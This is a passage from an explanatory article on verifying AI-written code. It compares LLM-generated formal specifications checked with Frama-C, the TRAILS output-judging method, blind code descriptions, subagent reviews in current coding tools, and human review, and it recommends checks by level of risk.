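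Formal specifications have the same weakness. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a written requirement and a C program, without saying whether the program was correct. The models wrote a specification, and the verifier Frama-C tried to prove that the program satisfied it. If the program is wrong, a faithful specification should make the proof fail.

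Wang and colleagues could classify a specification as faithful for only about a quarter of the 903 wrong programs. Frama-C proved a wrong program correct against 185 of the models' specifications. Of these, 111 followed the program's mistake and the other 74 were too weak to rule it out.

Proofs also failed for most correct programs. With GPT-5.5's specifications, Frama-C verified 126 of 500 correct programs and 33 of 903 wrong ones. A successful proof would therefore multiply the odds that a program is right by about 7, but a failed one is very weak evidence that it is wrong. Programs with nested loops were especially difficult, and Frama-C verified only 5 of the 172 correct ones. The models ran with reasoning off, so these figures probably understate what they can do.

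### Judging the output without the code

Tests need expected outputs, which a person may not have and a model may get wrong. TRAILS, the system in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026), doesn't need them in advance because it runs the program first. A model identifies different situations in the request and writes inputs for each. TRAILS runs the program on these inputs, then shows a model the request, one input and the program's output, but not the code, and asks whether the output is correct. It accepts the program if enough outputs pass, and a threshold of 80% worked best overall.

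In one example, two players take turns in a coin game and the program has to name the winner. A model given the code followed the code's logic and accepted the wrong winner. When given only the rules, the input and the output, it identified the contradiction. For the business-day function, the question would be whether 1 is the right answer when the only day given is Saturday 6 June. A person can answer that without any description of the code.

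Tambon and Papadakis compared TRAILS with a direct judge, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP is the number of correct programs accepted, TN the number of wrong programs rejected, FP the number of wrong programs accepted, and FN the number of correct programs rejected. A perfect judge scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.

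| Model | AI-written code, direct judge | AI-written code, TRAILS | Human-written code, direct judge | Human-written code, TRAILS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Devstral Small 24B | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

TRAILS did better in every case, but it used about 12 to 22 times as many tokens, and its scores on the human-written code were still low. Tambon and Papadakis chose the 80% threshold after seeing how several thresholds performed on the same programs, so the results may look slightly better than they should. All three models are small and open, and a leading model might gain less.

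TRAILS also discards inputs that crash the program, because either the input or the program could be at fault. It therefore accepted a program that worked for some inputs and never finished for others. Someone using the method by hand should look into crashes. TRAILS also missed bugs when none of its inputs triggered them.

### What each method hides

The explaining session never sees the request, whereas the test writer and the judge in TRAILS never see the code.

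These differences affect which shared errors get through. If the writing and explaining sessions both mistakenly treat 6 as Python's number for Saturday, the blind description will hide the bug. Tests and TRAILS can still catch it, because working out that a Saturday should give 0 doesn't require knowing how Python numbers the days. If the models all treat Saturday as a business day, the tests will be written with 1 as the correct result for a Saturday, and TRAILS will accept it. A blind description can still expose the problem, because "counts Monday to Saturday" will look wrong to a person who wanted Monday to Friday. It therefore makes sense to combine a blind description with at least one method that runs the code.

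Descriptions and tests also cover different inputs. A good description includes every condition in the code, even one that applies only on 29 February. A test finds an error in that condition only if somebody thinks to test that date, but the wrong output is then much harder to overlook than a phrase in a long description.

### Fresh reviews in current coding tools

Several coding tools can now start a review in a separate context. Claude Code can give work to subagents, which Anthropic describes as assistants that each have their own context window and instructions. Its `/code-review` command has a new subagent look for bugs in the current diff, the list of lines that a change adds or removes. Users can also write their own review prompt. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* suggests this wording for an unbiased analysis: "Use a subagent that does not see our previous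 discussion".

These reviews are usually direct judging, because the reviewer sees the code and the criteria together. Seeing both can help the reviewer catch problems that the diff alone would not reveal. In an example from an Anthropic course, a reviewer noticed that a program requested the same data every time it displayed a panel, although the written plan required it to store the data. But Anthropic warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and recommends asking only for gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

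A subagent can also write a blind description, but the main session has the request in its context and may include it in the subagent's instructions, so a separate run is safer. Lecture slides from UT Austin show how to save a diff to a file and start a new run of Claude Code that reads only the file and a review prompt. For a blind description, the run should start in an empty folder, and the only instruction should be to describe what the code does.

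Larger services review pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project). Anthropic's *Code Review* uses several agents that can examine the whole project, and is available to business customers as a research preview. A review costs $15 to $25 on average, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. Users can request a review from OpenAI's Codex by writing "@codex review" in a comment, and OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* explains how to ask Codex to fix the problems it finds. After any fix, earlier descriptions and test results no longer apply to the code.

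### Choosing between the checks

The table compares how well five checks catch misreadings, slips in the code, and wrong choices where the request leaves a gap.

| Check | Misreading | Slip | Gap in the request | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind description | Good, if the description is accurate | Fair, because the model may describe the usual program | Can reveal the choice, but only the person can reject it | One or two model calls and some reading | The description can hide the error |
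| Direct judging | Good, unless the judge misreads the request too | Good with a strong model | Poor | One model call, or $15–25 for a managed review | May reject correct code or accept the code's own logic |
| Tests from the request | Good, unless the test writer misreads the request too | Good, if an input triggers the error | Poor, unless somebody writes down the missing rule | Less than a cent for a small function in Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment | Covers only the chosen inputs, and expected answers may be wrong |
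| Formal verification | Good, if the specification is faithful | Very good, for everything the specification covers | Poor | High, often including expert time | Can prove that a program meets the wrong specification |
| Human review | Good, if the reviewer knows the request | Varies with skill and attention | Best, if the reviewer knows what the person wants | The reviewer's time | Slow, and people overlook errors in plausible code |

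The ratings are judgements based on experiments with different models and tasks, since no study has compared all five on the same programs.

For a throwaway script, the person can run the code on one or two inputs with known answers, then get one blind description and check it for unrequested behaviour. If the script changes or deletes files, the person should get the description first and do the trial run on copies. Further checks will probably take more time than the script saves.

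For a change to software that other people rely on, it is better to begin with a list of rules and a few worked examples. One session writes tests from the list, and another writes the code but isn't allowed to change the tests. Once the code passes, a fresh reviewer can compare the diff with the rules. A blind description is most useful for short pieces of code where a small error matters, such as calculations with dates or money. Someone who understands the purpose of the change should then approve it. According to Anthropic's course, the code-sharing site GitHub can count a bot's approval toward the required number, so a project has to require a person's approval explicitly.

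For safety-critical code, such as software that controls a medical device, a domain expert should settle the requirements before anybody writes code. Where formal verification is practical, the specification should be based on those requirements, not on the program. Before a verifier attempts the proof, a fresh session can describe the specification in English for the expert to compare with the requirements, as in claimcheck. The code still needs independent tests, expert review and any certification required in the field. A blind description can give reviewers another chance to notice a mistake, but they should not skip any of these other checks because the description matches the requirements.
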